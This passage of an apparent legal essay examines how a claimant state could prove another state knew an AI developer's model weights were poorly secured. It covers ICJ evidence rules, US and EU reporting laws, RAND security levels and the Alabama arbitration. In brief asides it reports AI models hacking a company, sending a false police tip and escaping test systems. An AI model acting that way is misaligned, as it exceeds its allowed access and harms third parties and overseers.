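A claimant could use the same method to connect the theft to the harm. If one account logged in to the developer's network and later rented the machines that ran the attack, it would link the two events, which comparing weights cannot do. Shared code would be weaker evidence, because hackers also buy and copy each other's tools. The FBI had help from other countries, including Britain and Poland, but in a model-weights case the developer, in the respondent state, would hold most of the login records.

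Even a perfect match doesn't show how the weights got out. Foreign hackers may have used a weakness that inspectors had reported to the government a year earlier, or an employee may have copied the file onto a drive without anyone noticing. The weights and the p-value would be the same in both cases, but only in the first would the claimant have much of a case that the government knew it was failing to secure the weights.

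## What the public record shows about a state's oversight of AI developers

Comparing weights can show which company a model came from, but a claimant needs documents and witnesses to show what that company's government knew. The most useful files are probably secret, though a good deal of evidence is public, especially in the United States and Europe. Most of this public evidence shows what the company knew, so the claimant must also show that the information reached officials or that they should have asked for it.

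### How the ICJ ranks its sources

The ICJ has almost no rules that exclude evidence. It will look at nearly anything and then decide how much it is worth.

In *Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, the Court held that press reports could not prove a fact by themselves, though they could corroborate other evidence. It warned that many reports may come from a single source, in which case they carry no more weight than that source. It gave particular weight to statements by high officials acknowledging facts unfavourable to their own state, which it said it could treat as "a form of admission".

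In its 2005 judgment in *Armed Activities*, the Court preferred contemporaneous evidence from people with direct knowledge and was wary of material that a party had prepared for the case. It gave special attention to evidence from witnesses cross-examined by experienced judges, citing the Porter Commission, a judicial inquiry that Uganda had set up in 2001 to investigate the plunder of Congo's natural resources. The Court relied on the commission's findings when it held Uganda responsible for looting by its soldiers.

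No government is known to have held an inquiry like that into an AI developer's security, so a claimant would have to rely on weaker evidence. Anne Neuberger's remark that the companies should do more is not an admission by the United States, because she had left the government when she made it. The *Financial Times* report on the two companies' security levels counts as one source, no matter how many outlets repeat it.

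Anthropic has acknowledged that its security might not stop the most skilled state hackers. This acknowledgement is better evidence, since companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses. It helps to prove that the weakness existed, but not that the government knew of it.

### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. Their agencies' knowledge probably counts as the United States' knowledge, because international law treats a regional government's organs as organs of the country. In *LaGrand* (1999), for instance, the ICJ held that the governor of Arizona had to act in line with the United States' international obligations.

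All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights, but none sets a minimum level of security.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| When a theft of weights is a reportable incident | If death or bodily injury results | If death or bodily injury results | If death or bodily injury results |
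| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The reporting rule has a serious gap. Suppose thieves copy a model in March and use it in June to shut down a foreign hospital, and patients die. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft becomes a "critical safety incident" only in June, when the patients die. Another category covers harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, but only if the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight. If human hackers direct the stolen model and only empty bank accounts, the developer may never have to report the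 theft.

This gap helps the respondent if the court requires actual knowledge, because the company could lawfully have kept quiet, but it counts against the respondent if the court asks what a careful government would have arranged to find out.

New York's record is especially awkward because its legislature first passed a broader rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes that version, which counted the theft of weights as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendment brought several definitions into line with California's, including the requirement of death or injury.

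A claimant could argue that New York understood why an early warning mattered and gave it up. New York would probably reply that lawmakers wanted companies to face one definition across the country, which is a respectable reason but not evidence that lawmakers didn't know why the warning mattered.

California's legislature also recorded in the law itself a concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including through hacking, and a finding that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public. The ICJ would probably take these statements seriously because they are official and were made before any theft. They show knowledge of the general risk and the possible harm, but the respondent can point out that California made the findings to justify regulating.

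The laws will not give a foreign government much insight into particular companies. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028, and its regulator may share incident reports with other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California may pass reports to the federal government. If it did, the federal government could hardly deny knowing their contents, but a claimant might never learn that they had been sent.

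The Illinois audits look more promising. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final act includes independent audits and requires frameworks to cover the security of weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the earlier engrossed bill, sets out how the audits would work. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law and its own framework, and describe any material deviations. The developer would then publish a report, redacted as needed to protect its cybersecurity. The copies it had to give officials could carry the same redactions.

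An auditor could therefore find that a company had broken its own rules on access to weights while the regulator saw only a report with that finding redacted. A court might ask why the regulator didn't demand the full text. An audit could also find full compliance with a weak framework, which would help the respondent even though the weights were poorly protected.

### Federal rules

The United States appears to have no general federal rule requiring private developers to secure their weights. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, describe the companies' security commitments as voluntary. They conclude that a government-enforced regime would need new legislation from Congress, and they expect such a regime to give the best protection against foreign states at the highest cost to industry.

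President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A separate rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

These documents are easy to prove, and the government would struggle to explain away what they show about its knowledge. Officials had identified weight security as something they needed to know about. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration also acknowledged that the government had to address security risks to American AI companies.

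The respondent state would do better to defend its policy than to deny that it knew of the failure. It could argue that it replaced mandatory reports with voluntary cooperation, and that strict rules would have let foreign rivals catch up. Whether the policy was reasonable would depend partly on what the cooperation involved, and little of that is public.

### Europe's reports go to Brussels

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition. The European Commission's *Recital 115* extends this to the model's physical infrastructure and, where appropriate, its whole life cycle. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce these rules, including by demanding information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's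 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that shows providers how to comply. Its safety and security chapter expressly covers model theft. Each developer sets its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, non-state hackers and "other expected threat actors". The last phrase should cover foreign intelligence services, but a developer has some room to argue that it doesn't expect them to attack.

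The developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains its goal and security measures and includes any available outside security reviews. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months.

A report like this could prove actual knowledge of a specific weakness. If it showed that a developer had planned to defend only against criminals, the AI Office would know that the weights were exposed to spies. But the AI Office is an organ of the European Union, so the best evidence about an American developer may be held by an institution whose knowledge is not attributed to the United States.

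France could make a similar argument about a French developer, because the Commission enforces Article 55. This would be less convincing, since a state should not be able to avoid its duty to other countries by handing supervision to someone else. The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one that anyone can download, so a developer behind the frontier may not have to report on its security.

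A state may have the power to demand reports from AI developers but lack the expertise to assess them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act relies heavily on industry regulating itself, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to supervise AI agents. A claimant could cite the paper as a warning that the regulator was too weak, while a respondent could cite it to show how difficult supervision was.

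### China's rules

China regulates AI companies closely, but foreigners can see more of its rules than of their results. Since November 2025, its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents have required network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

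The export proposal shows that Beijing wants to control some of the AI technology that companies send abroad, but it is little evidence of how well those companies guard against theft. The reporting rule is more useful to a claimant, because a Chinese developer that discovered a serious break-in should have reported it to the government, which could be asked to produce the report. The claimant would first have to prove the break-in, probably without any Chinese document that mentions it.

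### How secure the developers are

The usual yardstick for weight security comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for RAND. It defines five levels by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
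| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter by attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies around level 3. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below that level, and an undated summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most developers between levels 2 and 3. These three estimates may not be independent.

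Like Anthropic's admission, the estimates do not identify a particular vulnerability. But they were public, so a government that followed the subject at all should have known about them. The European Union in particular would find it hard to dismiss the scale as one institute's opinion, because the code of practice names RAND's study as guidance that developers can measure themselves against.

The respondent's best answer is that level 3 may have been reasonable at the time. The undated summary estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is only a first attempt to write down what level 5 requires. A claimant would do better to look for simpler measures that would have stopped this thief than to demand level 5.

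The companies' safety frameworks are another source. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds provisions on weight security in 11 policies. A framework shows what a company thought necessary, and a government that reads it knows what the company has promised. Some promises are loose. According to the critic ailabwatch, Google DeepMind's framework "recommends" security between levels 2 and 4, depending on what its models can do, but has no mechanism to hold the company to this.

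Securities filings are more formal, because a company that misleads investors can be sued, and they go directly to a federal agency. In an amended filing of November 10, 2026, before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. That is evidence that the United States had been told how powerful the next models might be. But the officials who review such filings check what companies tell investors and do not inspect servers. If a filing lists theft as a risk, the respondent can fairly answer that companies list almost everything that might go wrong.

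### Incidents and warnings in 2026

A series of incidents gave governments more specific information about the developers. attacksurfaceai writes that in April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The group could use the model, which is different from copying its weights. But if thieves later took the weights through another contractor, a claimant could argue that the United States had been warned about this kind of access.

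In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). The refusal suggests that the FBI had heard of the incident by then, but one can infer little from it about what the FBI knew before the disclosure.

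In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", so the public record includes a public authority's complaint about a named developer's slow detection.

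These incidents are indirect evidence about the security of the weights, because they involved AI agents getting out of test systems, while a theft of weights usually involves people breaking in. They suggest that the companies did not fully control what left their test systems and could take months to notice when something did. The respondent could reply that the companies disclosed the incidents themselves and then tightened their controls. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and Anthropic suspended live access for its internal evaluations.

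On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. A claimant would read it as an admission that security was not good enough. That may be unfair, since a careful company might delay training to improve security that was already good. The announcement proves nothing about what the United States knew before that date, so it is relevant only to later thefts.

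The next day, the UK AI Security Institute published test results relevant to the harm a stolen model could do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, as a thief could. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might have stopped them.

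The institute is part of the British government. If Britain were the respondent, the institute's results would show actual knowledge of what such models can do. In a case against the United States, they would show only that the information was public. The results also suggest a greater risk of theft, because an attacker might be able to use a model like this to break into a developer.

### Hearings, insiders and court files

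On June 4, 2026, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on AI security. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026) praised the subcommittee for its "sustained attention to the issue". A claimant could quote that to show that Congress knew about the general risk. But politicians' questions to a lobbyist are very different from the Porter Commission's examination of witnesses, and a legislature does not supervise companies day to day.

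Insiders can be much more specific. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is close to ideal evidence of notice, because a witness with direct knowledge described a specific weakness at a named company to an organ of the state. The main problem is that the testimony is old. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness long ago, and GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model. The claimant would want to know whether anyone in the government followed it up.

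California and Illinois now protect certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. Officials may receive more warnings as a result, but California exempts these reports, too, from its public records law. A claimant would usually learn of a report only if the employee went public.

Court files are stronger proof because lawyers can test the evidence. In February 2025, a US indictment charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with economic espionage. It alleged that he had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files concerned Google's AI chips and data centres, not model weights. Still, the Justice Department could not deny knowing that an insider at a leading AI company had been able to copy the company's secrets for months. The United States would answer that it acted diligently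 by catching him and putting him on trial.

*AI Security Priorities* provides weaker evidence of what officials thought. The more than 20 people consulted included government officials, and the group ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. The paper warns that developers face state threats that no company can handle alone. But it does not attribute these views to a particular government, so a respondent state could say its own officials disagreed.

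### Does openness punish the open?

Nearly all the public evidence about frontier developers comes from countries with free newspapers, public hearings and laws that require companies to publish information. A claimant has much less to cite against a government that allows none of these. Congo, for example, would have lacked some valuable evidence against Uganda if Uganda had never appointed the Porter Commission.

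American courts generally do not let an injured person use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because owners might otherwise put off repairs. The ICJ has no such rule, so an official who orders a frank review of AI security has to assume that another country's lawyers may use it as evidence.

A state that requires security frameworks, funds tests and questions companies in public can also cite the public record of this in its defence, as evidence of diligence. In *Pulp Mills*, for example, the ICJ considered monitoring data from Uruguay's own environmental regulator before it rejected the complaint about pollution. Records hurt a state's case mainly when they show that it learned of a problem and then did nothing.

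This answers most of the objection. An open state that acts reasonably should benefit from having records, but one that discovers a weakness and responds slowly may still be worse off than an equally slow closed state, because only the open state's delay is visible. A court could reduce this difference by counting an honest review in the state's favour.

The practical difference between open and closed states is also smaller than it first appears. American law keeps many of the most useful records from the public, including incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, so a claimant against the United States would have to rely mostly on general warnings and companies' own accounts. Closed governments, meanwhile, cannot plausibly deny all knowledge. China is among the countries that nominated experts to advise on Bengio and colleagues' report, which contains the warning about data centres.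 The published list of those countries does not include the United States.

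## Giving notice so that the state cannot deny knowledge

A claimant that finds too little in the public record can create its own evidence by warning the respondent before any harm happens. Lawyers call this giving notice. If thieves later take the weights, the claimant has to prove that the warning arrived, what it contained and what officials did next, instead of piecing together what they knew.

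Giving notice only helps a country that learns of the danger in time, which usually takes a capable intelligence service or well-informed allies. In the best precedent, which is more than 150 years old, the state that gave the warnings won its case.

### The warnings about the Alabama

Britain was neutral in the American Civil War (1861–65), and its Foreign Enlistment Act forbade anyone to equip ships there for either side. The Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, still sent a naval officer, James Bulloch, to buy warships in Liverpool. According to *The Diplomats Who Sank a Fleet* (Foster 2001), Bulloch got around the Act by having his ships leave Britain unarmed, under a British merchant captain, and meet another vessel at sea that brought the guns.

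Thomas Dudley, the American consul in Liverpool, hired detectives to find out what Bulloch was doing. He told Washington they were not "very estimable men" but the only people who would do the work, according to American Heritage's *The Man Who Stopped The Rams*. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, passed Dudley's findings to the foreign secretary, Earl Russell.

Their first attempt failed. *The Alabama Arbitration* recounts that on February 18, 1862, Adams told Russell that the *Oreto*, supposedly an Italian ship, was really for the Confederacy. *English Neutrality*, a partisan contemporary pamphlet, says that the customs officer questioned the builders, who thought the ship was going to Palermo, and then reported that its voyage was legitimate. The ship left in March and became the Confederate raider *Florida*.

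By then the Laird shipyard, across the river from Liverpool, was building a more powerful ship under the yard number 290. Britain later published the letters about her in its own defence, and they appear in the Office of the Historian's *Statement of facts relative to the Alabama*. The American warnings became steadily more detailed:

- On June 23, Adams wrote to Russell that a Confederate warship was nearly ready to leave, and enclosed a letter from Dudley. Within a week the government's senior lawyers advised that, if this was true, the ship plainly violated the Act.
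- On July 9, Dudley told customs who had talked about the ship and what they had said. He added that Bulloch visited her almost daily, and that the Spanish embassy had denied the builders' story that she was for Spain. He would not name his informants, who had spoken in confidence, but wrote that "little inquiry will confirm" what they said.
- On July 21, he produced six sworn statements. In one, a sailor named William Passmore swore that the captain who hired him had said they were going to fight for the southern government.
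- On July 23, his solicitor sent two more sworn statements and the opinion of a barrister, Robert Collier, that customs had a duty to detain the ship.

Customs declined to act each time. Its solicitor dismissed the July 9 letter as mostly hearsay and pointed out that customs would have to pay damages if it seized the ship and then lost in court. But a customs surveyor had already inspected the ship and found Dudley's original description correct except for the type of engine. The builders did not hide that she was a warship, but they would not discuss where she was going.

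The senior lawyers received the new papers on July 23. On July 29 they advised the government to seize the ship "without loss of time", but it had left that morning on what looked like a trial trip. According to *English Neutrality*, Russell told Adams that the sudden illness of the Queen's Advocate, one of the government's lawyers, had caused the delay.

Customs still had a chance to catch the ship. She lay at anchor off north Wales from the evening of July 29 until 3 a.m. on July 31, and Dudley reported on July 30 that she was in that area. Customs issued its first seizure orders later on July 31, to Liverpool and Cork, and did not alert the Welsh ports until August 1. The ship took on her guns near the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, destroyed about 70 American vessels.

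### How the arbitrators used the warnings

In an 1871 treaty, the two countries agreed to send the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva. The treaty's rules required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone from equipping a ship that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a friendly country.

Britain argued that it had grounds only for suspicion. It said that Passmore's was the only one of the first six statements that was both relevant and admissible in an English court, and that relying on a single witness would have been unsafe. In a passage printed in The Gazette, the government's official journal, it also argued that every American report had led to a watch on the ship, an inquiry and a reply to Adams, even when the report included no evidence.

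All five arbitrators found Britain at fault over the *Alabama*, though the British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, gave separate reasons and refused to sign the award. According to *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims*, Britain had failed to take effective measures in time "notwithstanding the warnings and official representations" of American diplomats. The arbitrators also held that Britain could not excuse itself by arguing that its laws gave it too little power to act.

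That last point would be valuable against a respondent with no law on weight security. If the respondent's regulator received a precise warning and replied that it had no authority to inspect the developer, the claimant could argue that the respondent should have given the regulator that authority.

The case also shows that a warning can count even if no court would admit it as evidence. Dudley's unnamed informants could not support a prosecution, but they gave officials good reason to look more closely. The warnings did not decide the case alone, because the arbitrators referred to all the facts about the ship's construction, many of which British officials could see for themselves. It is unclear how the arbitrators would have treated a warning that nobody could check.

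The arbitrators reached quite different results for the other ships:

| Ship | Was Britain responsible? | Vote | Reason in the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | Yes | 5–0 | No effective action despite warnings, and orders that came too late |
| *Florida* | Yes | 4–1 | Inadequate action despite repeated warnings, and negligence at Nassau |
| *Shenandoah*, before Melbourne | No | 5–0 | No lack of diligence |
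| *Shenandoah*, after Melbourne | Yes | 3–2 | Negligence while the ship recruited men in port |
| *Retribution* | No | 3–2 | None beyond the finding itself |
| *Georgia* and four others | No | 5–0 | None beyond the finding itself |
| *Sallie* and four others | Not considered | 5–0 | Want of evidence |

A court in Nassau had acquitted the *Florida*, but the arbitrators held that this did not relieve Britain of responsibility to the United States. A respondent state therefore could not rely too heavily on a decision by its own courts or regulators to clear a developer.

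The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant ship, the *Sea King*, and became a warship near Madeira. In an argument printed in The Gazette, Britain pointed out that nobody had fitted her for war on British territory. So an inspector in London would have had much less to find than the surveyor who visited the *Alabama*.

Melbourne was different because the authorities there knew they were dealing with a Confederate warship. The American consul sent them sworn statements about illegal recruiting, according to The Gazette. According to papers collected by the Office of the Historian, a witness said he had told the water police about new recruits and they replied that they could do nothing without orders. The award relies on the recruiting itself, which Britain admitted had taken place in secret, and doesn't mention these warnings.

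Under the award, the "absence of a previous notice" does not matter when a ship "carries with it its own condemnation". This follows a passage about the privileges of warships in foreign ports, so it probably means that Britain could have seized such a ship without first warning her captain. It is therefore poor authority for the idea that an injured state never needs to warn anyone.

Britain had to pay $15.5 million in gold. The award is a weaker precedent than its size suggests, because Britain had agreed to have the three rules applied in the arbitration while denying that they were already law in 1862. No treaty sets similar rules for AI developers.

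The Americans had made mistakes too. Some details in Dudley's warnings were wrong, and Foster notes that many of the ships American consuls reported had no Confederate connection. Adams had also arranged for an American warship, the *Tuscarora*, to intercept the *Alabama*, but its captain was too slow. Britain was still held liable. A notice with small errors can evidently still establish knowledge, although a government that sends dozens of false alarms can expect officials to take the next one less seriously.

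Britain learned from the affair. In the summer of 1863, according to a speech recorded in Hansard, Adams made at least four representations about two ironclad warships at the same yard. The government seized both before they were finished. Foster writes that after the *Florida* and the *Alabama*, Britain had to stop ships on justifiable suspicion alone. A state that has already lost one model after ignoring a warning would likewise have trouble justifying ignoring another.

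### Calls for help from Tehran

On November 4, 1979, militants stormed the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The attack lasted about three hours. The embassy telephoned the Iranian foreign ministry for help throughout, and the American chargé d'affaires, who happened to be at the ministry, asked in person. Iran sent no forces to stop the attack.

In its *Tehran Hostages* judgment (1980), the ICJ found that the US embassy's appeals for help had made the Iranian authorities "fully aware" of the urgent need to act. It also found that they knew their duties under the treaties on diplomats and had the means to carry them out. Iranian forces had cleared the embassy of attackers in February 1979, and officials had promised to protect it only days before the attack that November.

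The Court also relied on press and broadcast reports from many countries. It described the main facts as matters of public knowledge, and noted that the reports agreed with one another and with statements by Iranian officials. A government would struggle to claim ignorance of events broadcast around the world.

The embassy only had to say that it was under attack, because Iran had a clear duty to protect that particular building and anyone could see the crowd outside it. If the claimant saw thieves copying a model's weights, a telephone call might similarly be enough to make the respondent aware that it must act at once. But the officials who took the call could not see the theft for themselves, so the caller would have to tell them which company and, ideally, which machines were being attacked.

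### What Ukraine's notes to Russia achieved

In *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024), the ICJ considered how much information a state must supply before another state has to investigate. Ukraine complained that people in Russia were sending money to armed groups in eastern Ukraine. A treaty against financing terrorism requires a state to investigate when it receives information that an alleged offender may be on its territory.

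The Court set a fairly low threshold for this duty. The informing state doesn't need to know every detail of the offence, since an investigation is meant to find them, but a wholly unsubstantiated allegation is not enough. Some of Ukraine's diplomatic notes from 2014 met the test. They named suspects, described what they had allegedly done, and gave details of bank accounts and cards.

Russia replied that it could not identify or locate some of these people. The Court thought Russia should then have worked with Ukraine and specified what further information it needed, and found that Russia had broken its duty to investigate.

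But the same information did not oblige Russia to freeze the suspects' money or prosecute them. Those steps required reasonable grounds for suspicion, which the Court thought Ukraine had not provided. Ukraine also received no compensation on this point, only a finding that Russia had broken the treaty.

For model weights, this suggests matching the request to the evidence. A notice that names a developer and describes a plausible weakness might justify asking for an inspection. The claimant would probably need more evidence to demand that the government make the developer take its servers offline. The claimant would also have to persuade a court that general due diligence works like this treaty, which explicitly sets out the duty to investigate.

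### The United Nations norms

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Another is that states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks from their own territory on such infrastructure.

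The norms are voluntary, and *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) describes them as only the minimum that states could agree on by consensus. They still matter to a claimant because they apply even to states that deny any binding duty. A government that endorsed the norms will look bad if it ignores another state's warning.

Under the experts' 2021 report, a state should take reasonable steps to investigate and deal with a wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act or another state notifies it in good faith. The affected state should notify the state where the activity originates, which should acknowledge the message and make a reasonable effort to help establish what happened.

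The report does not treat a notice as proof of knowledge. It says that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it, and that notifying a state does not by itself imply that the state is responsible for the act. This is sensible, because otherwise any government could make a rival liable by sending it a letter. A delivered notice proves that officials received an allegation. Whether they knew of the danger depends on how credible the allegation was, what else they knew and what a reasonable check would have shown.

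The national positions that CCDCOE reproduces leave room to argue about whether a notification is credible. Japan would expect a state to act on a "credible notification" that a group it supports may be planning a serious attack, but does not define "credible". Austria concludes that the state in its example violated its duty when it rejected a notification and refused to investigate, but that state already knew about the hackers.

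A warning about weak security also fits these texts awkwardly, because they concern activity, and a badly protected server is not an activity. Under the 2021 report, a state is expected to end "ongoing activity" on its territory, and the United States accepts a duty to respond when notified of harmful activity "emanating from" its territory. A claimant notifying the United States should therefore mention any hostile activity it has seen, such as hackers using rented American machines to probe a developer's network. Another of the 2015 norms encourages responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities, which is closer to the problem, but it specifies little about what a government must do with a report.

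### What to put in a notice about weights

A useful notice would contain:

- the name of the developer and the system at risk;
- the weakness, described well enough for an inspector to check it;
- any reason to think that someone is about to exploit it;
- the harm that a stolen copy could do to the country sending the notice;
- what it wants the respondent to do, and by when;
- a contact for questions, and a request for written acknowledgement.

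Without the sentence about harm, the respondent could later say that it foresaw only a commercial loss to one of its companies. A deadline gives a court a date from which to measure delay. The acknowledgement proves that the notice arrived. Russell answered Adams's June 23 letter two days later, so Britain could hardly deny receiving it.

The more precise the warning is, the more it proves and the more it reveals. Suppose a foreign intelligence service discovers that a contractor's password is all anyone needs to reach a developer's weights. It could write any of these:

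| Warning | What it would help to prove the respondent knew | What it might reveal about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| "Spies want your AI companies' models" | The general risk, which was public already | Nothing |
| "This group is targeting this company" | A danger to a particular developer | That it watches the group |
| "Contractors there can reach the weights with only a password" | A specific weakness | That it has a source in the company or access to its network |
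| "Someone began copying the weights at 2 a.m. today" | A theft under way | That it can see inside the network, or inside the thief's |

A claimant would most want to have sent the last two, but its intelligence services would be most reluctant to send them. The respondent might fix the weakness and so cut off the sender's own access. It might also ask how a foreign government came to know so much about a private network, and accuse that government of breaking in. If the notice leaked, thieves would learn exactly where to go.

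Dudley's letter of July 9 suggests a way around some of this. He protected his informants by pointing officials to facts they could confirm on their own. A modern notice could ask the regulator to check whether every contractor's account at the company requires a second form of identification. An inspector could answer that in an afternoon, and the question could have come from a public report, a former employee or a guess. The sender could also look for lawfully obtained evidence of the same weakness, such as a security researcher's published work, and cite that. Court protections for sources come too late, because the sender has to decide what to reveal before it knows whether there will be a case.

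Keeping quiet is also risky, because the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility reduce compensation when the injured state contributed to its injury through a wilful or negligent act or omission. A respondent that learned of the claimant's silence would argue that one letter could have prevented the attack. A court might sympathise, particularly if the claimant had stayed silent to keep its access to the developer's network.

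### Staged notices

A claimant could start with a general warning and add detail only if the respondent takes it seriously. This limits what the claimant reveals to a state that would have ignored the warning anyway, and it produces a record of each reply. But if the respondent asks a sensible question, the claimant needs to answer it. After *Ukraine v. Russia*, a court may expect the respondent to ask for information it lacks, and a claimant that then refuses to explain would weaken its own case.

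The American warnings about the *Alabama* became a staged notice more or less by accident, and they show the danger of the method. A month passed between Adams's first letter and the sworn statements and barrister's opinion, and at each stage officials could wait for better evidence. A shipyard needs months to build a warship, but a thief may need only hours or days to copy a model. The first message about weights should therefore contain at least one fact that officials can check, and the sender should decide in advance what it would disclose in an emergency.

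### Notices through the company

Telling the developer's security team is usually the quickest way to get a weakness fixed. The team can change a password the same day, and it has less reason than a government to make a diplomatic issue of where the information came from.

A warning sent to the company does little to prove what the *state* knew, and the company may have no duty to pass it on. California's rules do not always require a company to report even an actual theft. A country that wants both a quick repair and a record should send the details to the company and tell the regulator at the same time that it has done so.

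The regulator should then check with someone other than the developer. In the pamphlet's account of the *Oreto*, the customs officer relied on the builders' word about where the ship was going, though they had the most to lose from an honest answer. A regulator that forwards a warning to the developer and accepts its assurance without checking would be making much the same mistake.

### Joint notices

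Several governments could sign one notice, as some already do with public advisories about hacking groups. This would make it harder for the respondent to work out whose spies supplied the information or to dismiss the warning as one rival's propaganda. Any signatory that the thief later attacked could cite the notice as evidence of what the respondent knew.

If five governments sign a notice based on one agency's report, the extra signatures add little to its reliability. Governments that have separate evidence should say so, even if they can't describe it. Governments issuing a joint notice also need time to agree on the text, and each additional government is another place from which the details could leak. A joint notice is therefore better suited to a weakness that has lasted for months than to a theft in progress, when the first government to notice should telephone the respondent.

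## How courts have weighed intelligence

Besides a record of warnings, some claimants may have a conclusion from one of their own intelligence agencies, based on intercepted messages or an informant, that the respondent knew how exposed the weights were. The judges would probably see the conclusion but not the evidence behind it, and the leading case suggests that they would give it little weight.

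### Arms for El Salvador

After the Sandinistas took power in Nicaragua in July 1979, the United States accused them of sending arms to rebels in El Salvador, and it supported the contras, armed groups fighting the Sandinista government. When Nicaragua sued, the United States argued that it was helping El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica defend themselves. The ICJ therefore had to decide whether arms were passing through Nicaragua and whether its government was responsible.

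The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985, after the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction, and filed nothing on the merits. But it had already submitted some evidence, and Nicaragua and the judges' own inquiries supplied more. The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) discusses these items, among others:

| Evidence | What it was meant to show | How the Court treated it |
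|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement by George Shultz, the US secretary of state | "Abundant evidence" that Nicaragua supplied and helped to direct the rebels | With great reserve, because he was a minister of a party to the case |
| 1983 report by a congressional intelligence committee | "With certainty", that arms crossed Nicaragua with the Sandinistas' help | Contrasted it with a 1980 presidential certification that Nicaragua was not supporting violence abroad |
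| Captured rebel documents | Aid passing through "Lagos", supposedly a code name for Nicaragua | Could not judge the code name without American experts, but noted one mention of Nicaragua by name |
| 1984 paper by the State and Defense Departments | Nicaraguan support for rebels, partly from unnamed intelligence sources | Noted that an attached map of arms routes did not show arms entering from Nicaragua |
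| Press reports of what defectors had said | Arms supplies and training near Managua | No great weight by themselves |

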